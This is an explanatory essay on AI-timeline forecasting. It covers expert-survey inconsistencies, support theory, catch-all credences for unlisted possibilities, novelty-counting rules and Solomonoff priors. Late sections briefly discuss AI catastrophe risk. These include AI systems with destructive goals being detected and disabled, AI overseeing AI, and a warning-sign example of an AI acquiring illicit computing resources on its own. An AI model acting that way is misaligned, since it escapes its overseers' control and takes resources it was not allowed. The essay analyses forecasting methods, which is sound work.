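F(t) is the forecaster's credence that the milestone will have arrived by date t. F can't fall as t gets later, because a milestone that has arrived by 2035 has also arrived by 2050. F need not approach 1, and any shortfall from 1 in the long run is her credence that the milestone never arrives. She can use the rule that F never falls to check her answers. Since F(2035) is 0.60 in her table, the year by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not can be no later than 2035. If she gives that year as 2038 when asked on another day, her answer contradicts the table.

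Many published figures depend on a condition, and readers must convert them before comparing them with others. The institute asked for the probability that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100 and then, supposing that it did, for the year. The conversion is

P(by t) = P(before 2100) × P(by t, given that it happens before 2100).

The median superforecaster gave 80% for this century and a conditional median year of 2047. Someone who held both views would have a credence of 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, in AGI by 2047. It would be a mistake to report 2047 as the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not. The median answers of the experts convert as follows:

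| AGI, as judged by the panel | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall figure reaches 50% when the conditional figure reaches 62.5%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts this at about 2057, seven years after the headline median.

Forecasts that assume no war or deliberate slowdown also need to be converted into overall probabilities. Someone might give a 50% chance of arrival by 2045 if there is no major disruption, a 20% chance of such a disruption, and a 10% chance of arrival by 2045 if one occurs. The overall chance is then 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10, or 42%.

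Forecasts for different milestones can also be tested against each other. If A can't happen without B, then A can't be more likely than B by the same date. For example, AI that outperforms every professional must also outperform every accountant, so the accountant milestone must be at least as likely. The superforecasters' 50% and 13% pass this test if AGI, as the follow-up defines it, requires "advanced AI".

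It is often hard to tell whether one milestone requires another. The institute also asked its panel how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares level 9 to the printing press or the industrial revolution, so it is a fair stand-in for transformative AI. In the 2026 survey the experts gave an average of 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or 35% to an impact at least this large. Yet their median answers imply only about 20% for AGI by 2039. If only AGI could have such an impact, the two figures would be hard to reconcile. Presumably many experts believe that AI could change the world this much while still failing in some occupations. Someone who had never thought of that route would mistakenly see a contradiction. So to apply this test, the forecaster needs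 to know something about the possible routes, which she could ignore when she divided the possibilities by date.

### Medians of consistent forecasts

A group's median answers can fail these tests even if every member passes them. Suppose three people fill in the invented forecaster's table, with these made-up credences:

| Arrival | First person | Second person | Third person | Median | Average |
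|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2035 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 33⅓% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 33⅓% |
| Later or never | 10% | 20% | 70% | 20% | 33⅓% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

All three are coherent, but their medians add up to 60%. The medians of the running totals are more consistent, because they can't fall from one date to the next when no individual total does. By 2050 the three totals are 90%, 80% and 30%, so their median is 80%. However, subtracting the 2035 median of 20% leaves 60% for 2036 to 2050, while the median answer for that period is 20%.

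If each panellist's answers total 100%, the average answers do too, which is why Murphy and colleagues report averages for questions of that kind. But multiplying two averages, or two medians, doesn't generally give the average or median of the panellists' individual products. Suppose three panellists give 100%, 80% and 30% to AGI this century, and 20%, 50% and 90% to its arriving by 2047 if it comes this century. Their credences in AGI by 2047 are then 20%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27% and an average of 29%. Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, and multiplying the two averages gives 37%. So the 40% by 2047 calculated above is right for a person who holds both median opinions, but it may not be the panel's median credence. To find that, the institute would have to multiply each member's two answers and then take the median of the results.

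### Two questions and two wordings

The best-known inconsistencies in AI forecasts come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues the year before. About 15% of those contacted replied.

Some questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others concerned "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machine intelligence in this sense seems to imply full automation, so full automation should be at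 least as probable by any date. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machine intelligence by 2047, based on 1,714 answers, and a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116, 69 years later, based on 774 answers.

The gap appeared in other surveys too. In the 2022 survey, the forecast dates were 2060 for machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the first survey, in 2016, machine intelligence was forecast to be 45 years away and full automation 122 years away.

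Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the questions. They randomly assigned half the respondents to give the probability of each milestone within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers, and the medians were:

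| What respondents had to supply | Machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

People who supplied years put an even chance of machine intelligence 20 years away, while people who supplied probabilities gave it a 30% chance within the same 20 years. The figures for full automation don't contradict each other outright, but a single person who held them all would expect almost nothing to change between years 40 and 50 and a great deal to change in the 20 years after that. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which put even odds of machine intelligence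 17 years away for one wording and 34 for the other. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a similar survey from 2019, in which timelines were 57% shorter when people supplied years rather than probabilities.

Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the two halves held different opinions to begin with. But each person saw only one wording, so nobody contradicted themselves.

Some individual respondents did break the rules. Grace and colleagues found 196 people, about 7% of the sample, whose probabilities for a milestone fell as the date got later, and removed those answers. Seven of the 196 gave probabilities that added up to exactly 100%. They had probably divided 100% between the periods, as the invented forecaster's table does, when the question asked for running totals, so their opinions may have been coherent.

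The analysis also introduces distortions. When some people answered "never" instead of giving a number of years, Grace and colleagues entered 100 million. As a result, the average answer for an even chance of full automation is about 784,000 years, although the median is 70. Grace and colleagues then fitted gamma curves, which always climb to 100% eventually and so can't represent a chance that full automation never happens. For one respondent who gave 90% at 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that other curves hardly changed the combined forecast, so the choice of curve can't explain the 69-year gap.

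Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap between the forecasts for machine intelligence and full automation, but they suggest several possibilities. The question about machine intelligence included the assumption that science would continue without major negative disruption, while the question about full automation didn't. This can't account for much of the gap. By Adamczewski's calculation, the combined forecast for full automation reaches 20% only in 2051, so it is still below 20% in 2047, when the forecast for machine intelligence is 50%. Even a disruption that made machine intelligence impossible would need a probability of more than 60% by 2047 to bring that 50% below 20%. Respondents may also have read the definitions differently, for example by counting physical work only in the question about occupations, or by dating automation to when companies would adopt the machines.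 Finally, earlier questions may have influenced the answers about full automation. People first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last automated, which was most often one in computing or mathematics.

### Three scenarios and no fourth

The institute's first survey of the panel, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. One critic had objected that it offered no "none of these" option. One of the institute's researchers replied that panellists only had to say which scenario matched best, so a world with even less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. This rule covers every outcome, because one of the three descriptions will always be nearest, barring ties. But it makes the edges of the categories depend heavily on the reader. The critic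 put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario by the end of 2030 well below one in a thousand, while some panellists thought AI had already reached it in 2025.

A second objection was more damaging. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one. But the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

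The share of the panel that a panellist expects to choose "rapid" can differ from the probability she gives to rapid progress. For example, she might give rapid progress a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is then 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 15%, or 30%. Another panellist might also write 30% because she is certain that progress will be hard to classify and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute penalised the square of the error, so the first panellist's best answer is 30%. If it had penalised the absolute error, her best answer would have been 15%.

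At least one panellist later said he had answered as if the question asked for a probability, and nobody knows how many others did so. The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It had asked about the share of votes because that can be scored in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. The 2026 question about AGI still uses a vote but asks for the probability of a majority.

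### Events and their descriptions

Psychologists had seen similar inconsistencies in much simpler problems. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people why a car might fail to start. A fault tree sorts the possible causes into branches, such as the fuel system, the ignition and vandalism, with a last branch for "all other problems". Some participants saw a full tree and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each of seven branches. Others saw a tree with three branches missing. They should have moved the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems", but they were quite insensitive to what the tree left out. Mechanics made the same error despite their experience. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still adjusted too little.

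The invented forecaster's last row resembles that last branch. It covers every obstacle that could delay transformative AI past 2050, including those she hasn't thought of, and the car experiments suggest that she will give those too little probability. But she could also underestimate the first row by overlooking routes to an early arrival, so she can't tell from the experiments whether to shift her forecast earlier or later.

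Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. A description H has a degree of support s(H), which reflects the evidence and examples that it brings to mind. The judged probability of H, when the alternative is A, is

s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(A)).

More detail usually increases a description's support. Suppose "transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035" has a support of 6 for the forecaster, and "it does not arrive by then" has 4. She will say 6/10, or 60%. Now suppose the alternative is reworded as "a moratorium, a war over chip factories, a shortage of electricity or anything else prevents it". The event is the same, but the new description has a support of 6, so she will say 50%. If the alternative keeps its original wording and the routes to an early arrival are spelled out instead,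 the support for arrival might rise from 6 to 9, and her answer to 9/13, or 69%.

Participants took the last digit of their own telephone number and estimated what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%. Taking a listed item as a hint that it matters does not explain this result, because a telephone number gives no hint about family size.

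In this theory, the probabilities of two opposite descriptions always add up to 1, because the formula divides the same total between them. The forecaster's credences in arrival and non-arrival by 2035 could therefore sum to 100% and still change with the wording. When people judge three or more possibilities separately, each against "everything else", the probabilities tend to add up to more than 100%. Later experiments suggest that even the probabilities of two opposite descriptions can fail to add up to 1. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports some pairs of judgments that added up to more than 1 and others that added up to less.

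Support theory may explain part of the gap between forecasts of machine intelligence and forecasts of full automation. Someone who has just thought about surgeons, and then about a job that will be among the last to be automated, has concrete reasons in mind why full automation might not have happened by a given date. But this explanation is after the fact, and thinking about truck drivers might have made automation seem closer. The theory also does not obviously explain why people who answer with years give earlier dates than people who answer with probabilities.

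The number of rows in a table can affect the probabilities people assign. When *Fault Trees* presented one branch as two, people judged it more important. Probability judgments tend to vary with how someone has divided up the possibilities, which psychologists call partition dependence. One proposed cause is that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little.

Suppose that each of the forecaster's figures is one quarter an equal share and three quarters her considered opinion. With three rows, an equal share is 33⅓%, so a considered opinion of about 13% for "later or never" becomes 0.25 × 33⅓% + 0.75 × 13%, or about 18%. If her table had instead listed 2051 to 2070, after 2070, and never separately, it would have had five rows with equal shares of 20%. She would then have given those three rows a total of 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 13%, or about 25%. Both tables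 are complete and add up to 100%. She can look for this effect by filling in a second table with different divisions before looking back at the first.

### Missing credences and faulty measurements

Inconsistent survey answers might be poor measurements of credences that people do have, and some clearly are. The respondents who divided 100% between periods had misread the question, and the panel's 23% was an estimate of something else. Different people answered the different wordings, so comparing their answers can't show that any one person held two opinions.

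But 1,714 people answered the question about machine intelligence, and random errors should largely cancel out in a sample of that size, yet the difference between 17 and 34 years remained. Calling the difference measurement error also assumes that there is a true value to measure. Grace and colleagues say they don't know whether either wording is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI, such as human extinction. Different ways of asking produced answers nearly six orders of magnitude apart, and the estimates were much lower when people saw example odds of improbable events. These people probably had no settled figure for the questions to measure.

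Adamczewski notes that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" because it depends so much on wording. He combines the answers anyway, because science often has to aggregate things that differ in some respects. He treats the questions about machine intelligence and full automation as two versions of one question, and pooling the answers gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One of his reasons for pooling is that readers otherwise pick the version they like. Of the seven articles he found that reported either result, six reported only the one for machine intelligence. The pooled forecast summarizes the answers fairly, but it can't show that the respondents had credences.

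A different experiment could tell the two explanations apart for individuals. Researchers could ask one group for years and then for probabilities, and ask another group in the opposite order. They could then show all the participants where their answers conflict and let each person settle on one forecast. If both groups settled on similar figures, that would suggest that the participants had an underlying opinion which their first answers had measured badly. If each group stayed close to its first answers, the participants probably made up their figures when they heard the question. Savage would have expected some initial conflict, since he used his axioms to find inconsistencies in his own preferences and then corrected them. On his approach, a person might acquire a credence only by making such corrections.

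The forecaster can partly correct herself in the same way. Savage's theory attaches probabilities to events, so she must give arrival by 2035 the same probability however it is described. If she says 60% when given the short description and 50% when a colleague lists the obstacles, she must choose one figure, but the rules of probability don't determine which to keep. The list made her think harder about the obstacles but not about the routes to an early arrival. If she lists those routes too, the supports in the example become 9 and 6, and her forecast returns to 60%. She can't list routes or obstacles that nobody has described, and rewording the question won't reveal them.

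## Setting aside probability for developments no one has listed

The invented forecaster can break down her 60% by what she thinks will mainly decide the date. AI companies may keep making progress with their present methods, or progress may stall because they run short of computing power or money. She also sets aside some probability for developments she hasn't thought of.

| What mainly decides the date | Credence (illustrative) | Chance of arrival by the end of 2035 in that case | Contribution to the forecast |
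|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on present methods | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| A stall for lack of computing power or money | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Something not on the list | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Total | 100% | | 60% |

The third row is a catch-all, the proposition that something not on the list is true. It allows for surprises, which a fixed list of states excludes, as Svetlova and van Elst note in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (2014). But the forecaster has to give the catch-all a probability, here 20%, and estimate the chance of arrival by 2035 if it is true, here 40%. She can base the 80% in the first row on recent trends in AI and the 40% in the second on how long earlier shortages lasted. It is much less clear what could support either number in the third.

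The two listed developments contribute 52 points out of a possible 80, so on their own they imply a 65% chance of arrival by 2035. If c is the size of the catch-all and q is the chance of arrival by 2035 when it is true, her forecast is

(1 − c) × 65% + c × q.

With c at 20%, the forecast can be anywhere from 52%, if unlisted developments always prevent arrival by 2035, to 72%, if they always bring it about. With c at 40%, the range is 39% to 79%. If q were 65%, the size of the catch-all would not affect the forecast.

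### What the forecaster can mean by "something else"

A forecaster who sets aside probability for "something not on the list" could mean every possibility incompatible with those she has thought of. Steele and Stefánsson call this the objective catch-all and doubt that anyone can understand it. To know what is left off her list, she would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, including those she can't describe, and Steele and Stefánsson aren't sure that the idea of a complete set makes sense. They prefer a subjective catch-all, which stands for the possibilities that a person can't specify but thinks she may have left out.

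People often use similarly vague propositions. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without thinking of specific ones, such as a collision between cars or a flock of swooping magpies. In Steele and Stefánsson's view, the main difference is that the commuter leaves out details that don't matter to the decision, while the forecaster leaves out details she doesn't know, which may matter a great deal.

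A subjective catch-all can even have a betting price. The forecaster could sign and date her list today, then buy a ticket that pays if a judge in 2036 decides that the main influence was something not on the list. The judge would need to know only what is on the list and what happened.

Steele and Stefánsson also propose a test for the probability someone sets aside for possibilities she hasn't listed. In their example, someone thinking of going to the beach gives 0.4 to sunshine, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some weather she has overlooked. If she expects to become more confident of that third possibility once she learns what it is, she should raise the 0.2 now. More exactly, her present credence should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The test assumes that only greater awareness will change her opinion, so it excludes, for example,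 the effects of a mind-altering drug.

The forecaster passes the test if she thinks her 20% catch-all is equally likely to become 10% or 30% when she knows more. She fails if she thinks it is equally likely to stay at 20% or rise to 40%, because the average is then 30%. She can test the 40% chance of arrival in much the same way. But a catch-all of 5% or 50% could pass too, so she can use the test to find a number she doesn't really believe, but not to decide which number to believe. The test also doesn't determine how she should redistribute her credences when she discovers a particular omission.

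### Evidence and an undescribed hypothesis

The catch-all also makes it difficult to update on evidence. To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster needs to know how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and she cannot work this out for a hypothesis she has not described. Suppose that the models released in 2028 improve much less than she had hoped. She had given this result a 20% chance if present methods keep progressing and a 60% chance if there is a stall. If she gives it a 10% chance under the catch-all, her credence in the catch-all falls from 20% to about 7%. If she gives it a 90% chance, her credence rises to about 39%. In both cases the odds between the listed developments move from 5 to 3 in favour of progress to 9 to 5 in favour of a stall, because they don't depend on the chance she gives the result under the catch-all.

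Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related objection to estimates of the risk that AI will destroy humanity. His paper is a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who describe four ways humanity might survive:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
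- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable systems that do have destructive goals.

Destruction requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that those before it have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

Grossi uses the term "state-space uncertainty" for doubt about whether such a list is complete. Cappelen and his co-authors had suggested adding an item for other survival stories. If this catch-all also has a 50% chance of failing, the risk halves to 3.125%. If it instead contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.5⁸, or 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or a range, and that one can estimate the overall risk only by making some assumption about it. He adds that nobody knows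 how the unlisted stories would affect one another or the four on the list.

The estimate swings so much partly because each added way of surviving multiplies the risk by another fraction, so a few unlisted ones can reduce it almost to nothing. The invented forecaster adds alternatives together instead, and an unlisted development can't push her forecast outside 52% to 72% as long as she gives the catch-all 20%. Under Steele and Stefánsson's test, anyone who expected to find several more stories would also have to reject the 50% in Grossi's example, though the test wouldn't provide a replacement. If the forecaster accepts Grossi's conclusion, she can report 65% on the assumption that one of her two listed developments decides the date, and give no forecast for other cases.

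Describing a known possibility more carefully can also change an estimate. Grossi notes that people would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI itself has acceptable goals. If half of all oversight methods rely on AI in this way, oversight has only a 25% chance of success once AI's goals have turned out badly, and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.375%.

Grossi separates this from option uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of an action. He suggests that research on nuclear power largely stopped after accidents such as Chernobyl, and the world kept using older, less safe reactors. An attempt to ban AI research might likewise leave people with outdated methods of control if someone built a powerful system anyway. The forecaster's second row has a similar problem. A chip shortage could delay transformative AI, or it could bring it sooner by pushing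 companies to find more efficient methods.

### Counting past surprises

Grossi uses historical examples of unforeseeable technology to argue that forecasting is often impossible. Engineers developed the steam engine to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to apply for a patent on the laser because nobody there saw a use for it in telephony. A record of such surprises is also evidence about how often they happen. Steele and Stefánsson say that people can learn to recognise the kinds of situation, such as new or very complex ones, in which they have overlooked things before.

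Several economists have built this idea into decision theory. Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that people who have repeatedly become aware of new possibilities should infer that there are more to come. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø published a theory in 2017 for a person who knows there may be possibilities she is unaware of and has beliefs about whether she will discover something new. Steele and Stefánsson report that Karni and Vierø interpret the value she places on the catch-all as how much she generally likes being surprised. Steele and Stefánsson think this value can rest on more ordinary evidence. For example, someone considering whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere might expect the unforeseen effects to be bad because those of earlier technologies often were.

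Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, gives exact formulas for the probability of novelty. The simplest comes from an urn model that starts with one black ball of positive weight θ. Heavier balls are more likely to be drawn. Drawing the black ball means that something of a new kind turns up. The black ball then goes back into the urn with a ball of a new colour, which has weight 1 and represents the new kind. Drawing a coloured ball means that a known kind turns up again, and the ball goes back with another of the same colour and weight.

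Every draw therefore adds exactly 1 to the weight of the coloured balls. After n draws they weigh n, the whole urn weighs n + θ, and the black ball still weighs θ. So

P(the next item is of a new kind) = θ ÷ (n + θ),

and a kind that has turned up k times has probability k ÷ (n + θ) of turning up next.

According to Schipper, the British mathematician Augustus De Morgan published the θ = 1 version in 1838, and it is probably the oldest explicit rule for predicting novelty. The version for any θ comes from Warren Ewens's 1972 work in population genetics, where the new kinds are mutations.

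To use the rule, the invented forecaster might take twelve earlier technologies, ask what mainly decided when each one arrived, and sort the answers by kind. With n = 12, De Morgan's rule gives a probability of 1/13, or 7.7%, that the arrival of transformative AI will depend on something of a new kind. With θ = 3, the probability is 3/15, or 20%, the number in her table.

She therefore has to justify θ. One way is to consider what the rule implies after a single case. The probability that the second case will be of a different kind is θ ÷ (1 + θ), which is 50% for θ = 1 and 75% for θ = 3. She can also look at how varied her twelve cases are. Adding up the probability of a new kind at each case gives an expected total of about 3.1 kinds for θ = 1 and 5.3 for θ = 3. Finding exactly five kinds is about 2.7 times as probable under θ = 3 as under θ = 1, while finding exactly three is about 3.4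 times as probable under θ = 1 as under θ = 3. Twelve cases therefore give her only limited guidance in choosing θ.

The number of kinds affects her prediction only through her choice of θ. Once she has fixed θ, twelve cases of a single kind and twelve cases all of different kinds give the same probability of novelty. This is hard to accept, and a more general rule avoids it by making every novelty increase the chance of another. In the urn, each draw of the black ball now adds a little more black weight, α, and correspondingly less of the new colour. After n draws that have produced m kinds,

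P(the next item is of a new kind) = (α × m + θ) ÷ (n + θ).

With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability that the next case is of a new kind is 15% if the first twelve cases were of two kinds and 38% if they were of eight. Schipper credits the statistician Sandy Zabell with proving in 1997 that the rule must have this form under certain conditions, mainly that the chance of a new kind depends only on how many cases and how many kinds have been seen, and that the chance of a known kind depends only on how many cases have been seen and how many were of that kind.

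Schipper's contribution is to derive these probabilities from choices, as Savage did for ordinary events. A person can't bet on a kind of development she has never heard of, but she can bet that the third case will be of the same kind as the second, or that the fourth will be unlike any before it. If her preferences among such bets meet certain conditions, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with probabilities from one of these rules, and we can infer her θ and α from her choices. Schipper uses the economist Peter Wakker's version of expected utility theory, partly because Savage's probabilities are only finitely additive.

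One of Schipper's conditions is that the order of the cases doesn't matter. For example, two cases of one kind followed by one of another must be as probable as one case of the first kind followed by two of the second. With θ = 1, both sequences have a probability of 1/6. The condition is reasonable if each case comes about in much the same way. But the order would matter if inventions now depend on new kinds of development more often than they did a century ago, or if AI systems that do research make surprises more frequent.

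The grouping of cases also matters. The forecaster will find at most three kinds in her history if she uses only the categories "technical", "economic" and "political", but she may find twelve if she describes every case in detail. Her choice of which technologies to count can also have very large effects. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared classes of precedent for the risk that AGI causes human extinction by 2070, such as the impact of human intelligence or of corporations. The starting probability ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes one chose and how one combined them.

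These rules also estimate something slightly different from her catch-all. They give the chance of a development unlike any in her twelve cases, whereas the catch-all covers everything missing from her list of two. Public backlash, which Klee accused Beckstead of leaving out, had already held up nuclear power. If backlash decided two of her twelve cases, it has a 2/15 (13%) chance of deciding the next one when θ = 3. She must either add it to her list or enlarge her catch-all from 20% to 33%. Going through past cases may help her most by reminding her of possibilities she could have listed.

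### A prior over every computable hypothesis

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to assign probabilities without listing the possibilities. Suppose the history of the world is written as a long string of zeros and ones, and a hypothesis is a computer program that prints such a string. If we write programs by tossing a coin for each binary digit, the probability of getting a particular 10-digit program is 1 in 1,024, and for a particular 20-digit program it is about 1 in a million. Simple hypotheses have short programs, so they start out more probable.

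Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, defines the prior probability of a string x, for a programming language U, as

λ(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p that make U print a string beginning with x,

where the sum includes only programs without superfluous digits at the end. The probability that the next digit is 1 is λ(x followed by 1) ÷ λ(x).

*Against strong bayesianism* explains that the method uses programs because nobody has a high-level language that can describe every way the universe could be. The only option is to go through all possible Turing machines, which are idealised computers. A program that simulates a world in which some new invention brings transformative AI in 2033 then has a probability, even if no one has a word for the invention. The forecaster wouldn't need a catch-all to cover developments whose course a computer could in principle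 calculate.

The resulting numbers aren't quite coherent. Some programs print the string x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 can add up to less than the probability of x. Neth describes two solutions: rescaling the numbers, or counting the difference as the probability that the string ends at x.

A more serious problem is that no computer can calculate the prior. People can calculate approximations, for example by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any computable prior gives zero probability to some computable string. One such string starts with 0, and each later digit is 1 if the prior gives 1 a probability of less than one half, given the digits so far, and 0 otherwise. The prior never gives the correct next digit a probability of more than one half, so the probability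 it gives to the first 21 digits is less than one in a million, and this probability shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. A forecaster who uses an approximation therefore still leaves possibilities out, and they are much harder to recognise than missing items on a list.

The prior also depends on the programming language. After ten zeros, most people would expect another zero. In an ordinary language, the instruction "print zeros for ever" is also shorter than "print ten zeros and then ones for ever". But someone could design a language in which the second instruction is a single basic command. In that language it is the simpler hypothesis, and the prior may favour a 1 as the next digit.

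Defenders reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. A program of fixed length can translate one language into another. If that program has 100 digits, switching languages can make a string at most 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable, however long the string is, and with enough data the two priors almost certainly come to agree. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, say that the choice of language matters only for short strings, and that starting with all existing scientific knowledge largely removes the problem. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) counters that the choice of language can overwhelm any finite amount of data, and that no language is privileged.

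Both sides can be right, because enough data will bring together the predictions from any two given languages, but for any given set of data someone can still devise a language that outweighs it. A forecaster who must give a number today has only the data available today. Neth adds that if the forecaster uses a computable approximation, even unlimited data may not help, because two approximations can rule out different strings and their predictions can differ forever.

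Averaging over languages doesn't solve the problem either. Each universal machine amounts to a language, and Young (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a weighted average of Solomonoff priors over all universal machines is itself a Solomonoff prior for some universal machine. The result depends on the weights instead of the language.

### Whether ordinary evidence can outweigh the prior

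*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* uses this dependence on language to argue that there is no single correct figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe. The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same value on the available evidence. The chance that an asteroid destroys humanity is canonical, even though no such impact has happened in human history, because astronomers can track asteroids and agree on how they move.

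For AI, the essay imagines two ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power. One thinks in a language suited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of advanced AI to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. The other uses a language suited to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who mocked that comparison with a parable about an approaching asteroid. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence on one hypothesis ÷ its probability on the other).

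If both hypotheses predict the history of AI so far equally well, the last factor is 1 and the odds are still those set by the choice of language. New evidence may even make the reasoners disagree more. When a model finds many previously unknown security flaws, one reasoner may conclude that AI is getting out of control, and the other that governments will now recognize the danger and regulate it.

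The effect could be large, as the invented forecaster's listed developments show. Suppose that progress on present methods takes ten fewer binary digits to describe than a stall in one language, and ten more in another. If these are the only two hypotheses, the first language gives odds of 1,024 to 1 for progress and a forecast of almost exactly 80% for arrival by 2035. The second gives a forecast of almost exactly 40%.

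But ordinary evidence could overcome a difference of this size. Ten independent observations, each twice as probable under a stall as under continued progress, would cancel odds of 1,024 to 1, and ten more would reverse them. Arguments about AI draw on much everyday knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics. People can also predict an unprecedented event from familiar laws, as the asteroid example shows. The essay answers that more data help only if they fit one hypothesis better than the other. Its theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the data on AI fail to do so.

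The premise is weaker for arrival dates than for catastrophes. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2070 should disagree about what the best models will be able to do in 2028, so they won't have to wait decades for relevant evidence. But the premise often holds for unlisted developments. If an invention or a political crisis in 2033 will decide the date but has left no trace yet, forecasters can't tell today whether it is coming. Abundant evidence can therefore help the forecaster much more in setting the 50% and 30% she gives to listed possibilities than in setting the 20% she reserves for unlisted ones.

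The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on observable events that must come before a catastrophe, and on what each would mean. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own. Forecasters of arrival dates could likewise agree on milestones, but only on routes they have thought of.

The essay separately argues that if the catastrophe is defined as humanity permanently losing its potential, no finite stretch of history can prove it has happened, since humanity might always recover later. The same problem applies to "Transformative AI never arrives", which is part of the forecaster's last row of dates. "Transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035" can be checked when that date comes, although people may dispute whether the AI of 2035 is transformative.

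### Where the two numbers can come from

The forecaster can use a record of past surprises to estimate how much probability to set aside for unlisted developments, but no method gives her both numbers she needs without requiring her to make further choices.

| Method | Size of the catch-all | Chance of arrival by 2035 if it is true | What she must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective catch-all | Any size that she doesn't expect to revise in a particular direction | Any figure that passes the same test | Both numbers |
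| De Morgan's rule, twelve cases | 7.7% | Not supplied | The cases and how to group them |
| Ewens's version with θ = 3 | 20% | Not supplied | The same, and θ |
| Zabell's rule with θ = 1 and α = 0.5 | 15% for two kinds, 38% for eight | Not supplied | The same, θ and α |
| Universal prior | No separate catch-all needed | Part of the overall forecast, which no one can compute | The language, and an approximation |

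If she keeps the 40% chance of arrival and takes the size from one of the counting rules in the table, her forecast for 2035 lies between 55% and 63%. If she keeps the size at 20% and varies the chance of arrival from 10% to 90%, it lies between 54% and 70%. The chance of arrival matters more here, and counting surprises doesn't supply it. She could estimate it by taking the cases in her history that introduced a new kind of development and counting how many brought the technology forward. But with five such cases, reclassifying one would change the estimate by 20 percentage points.

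## Revising the forecast when a new possibility comes to light

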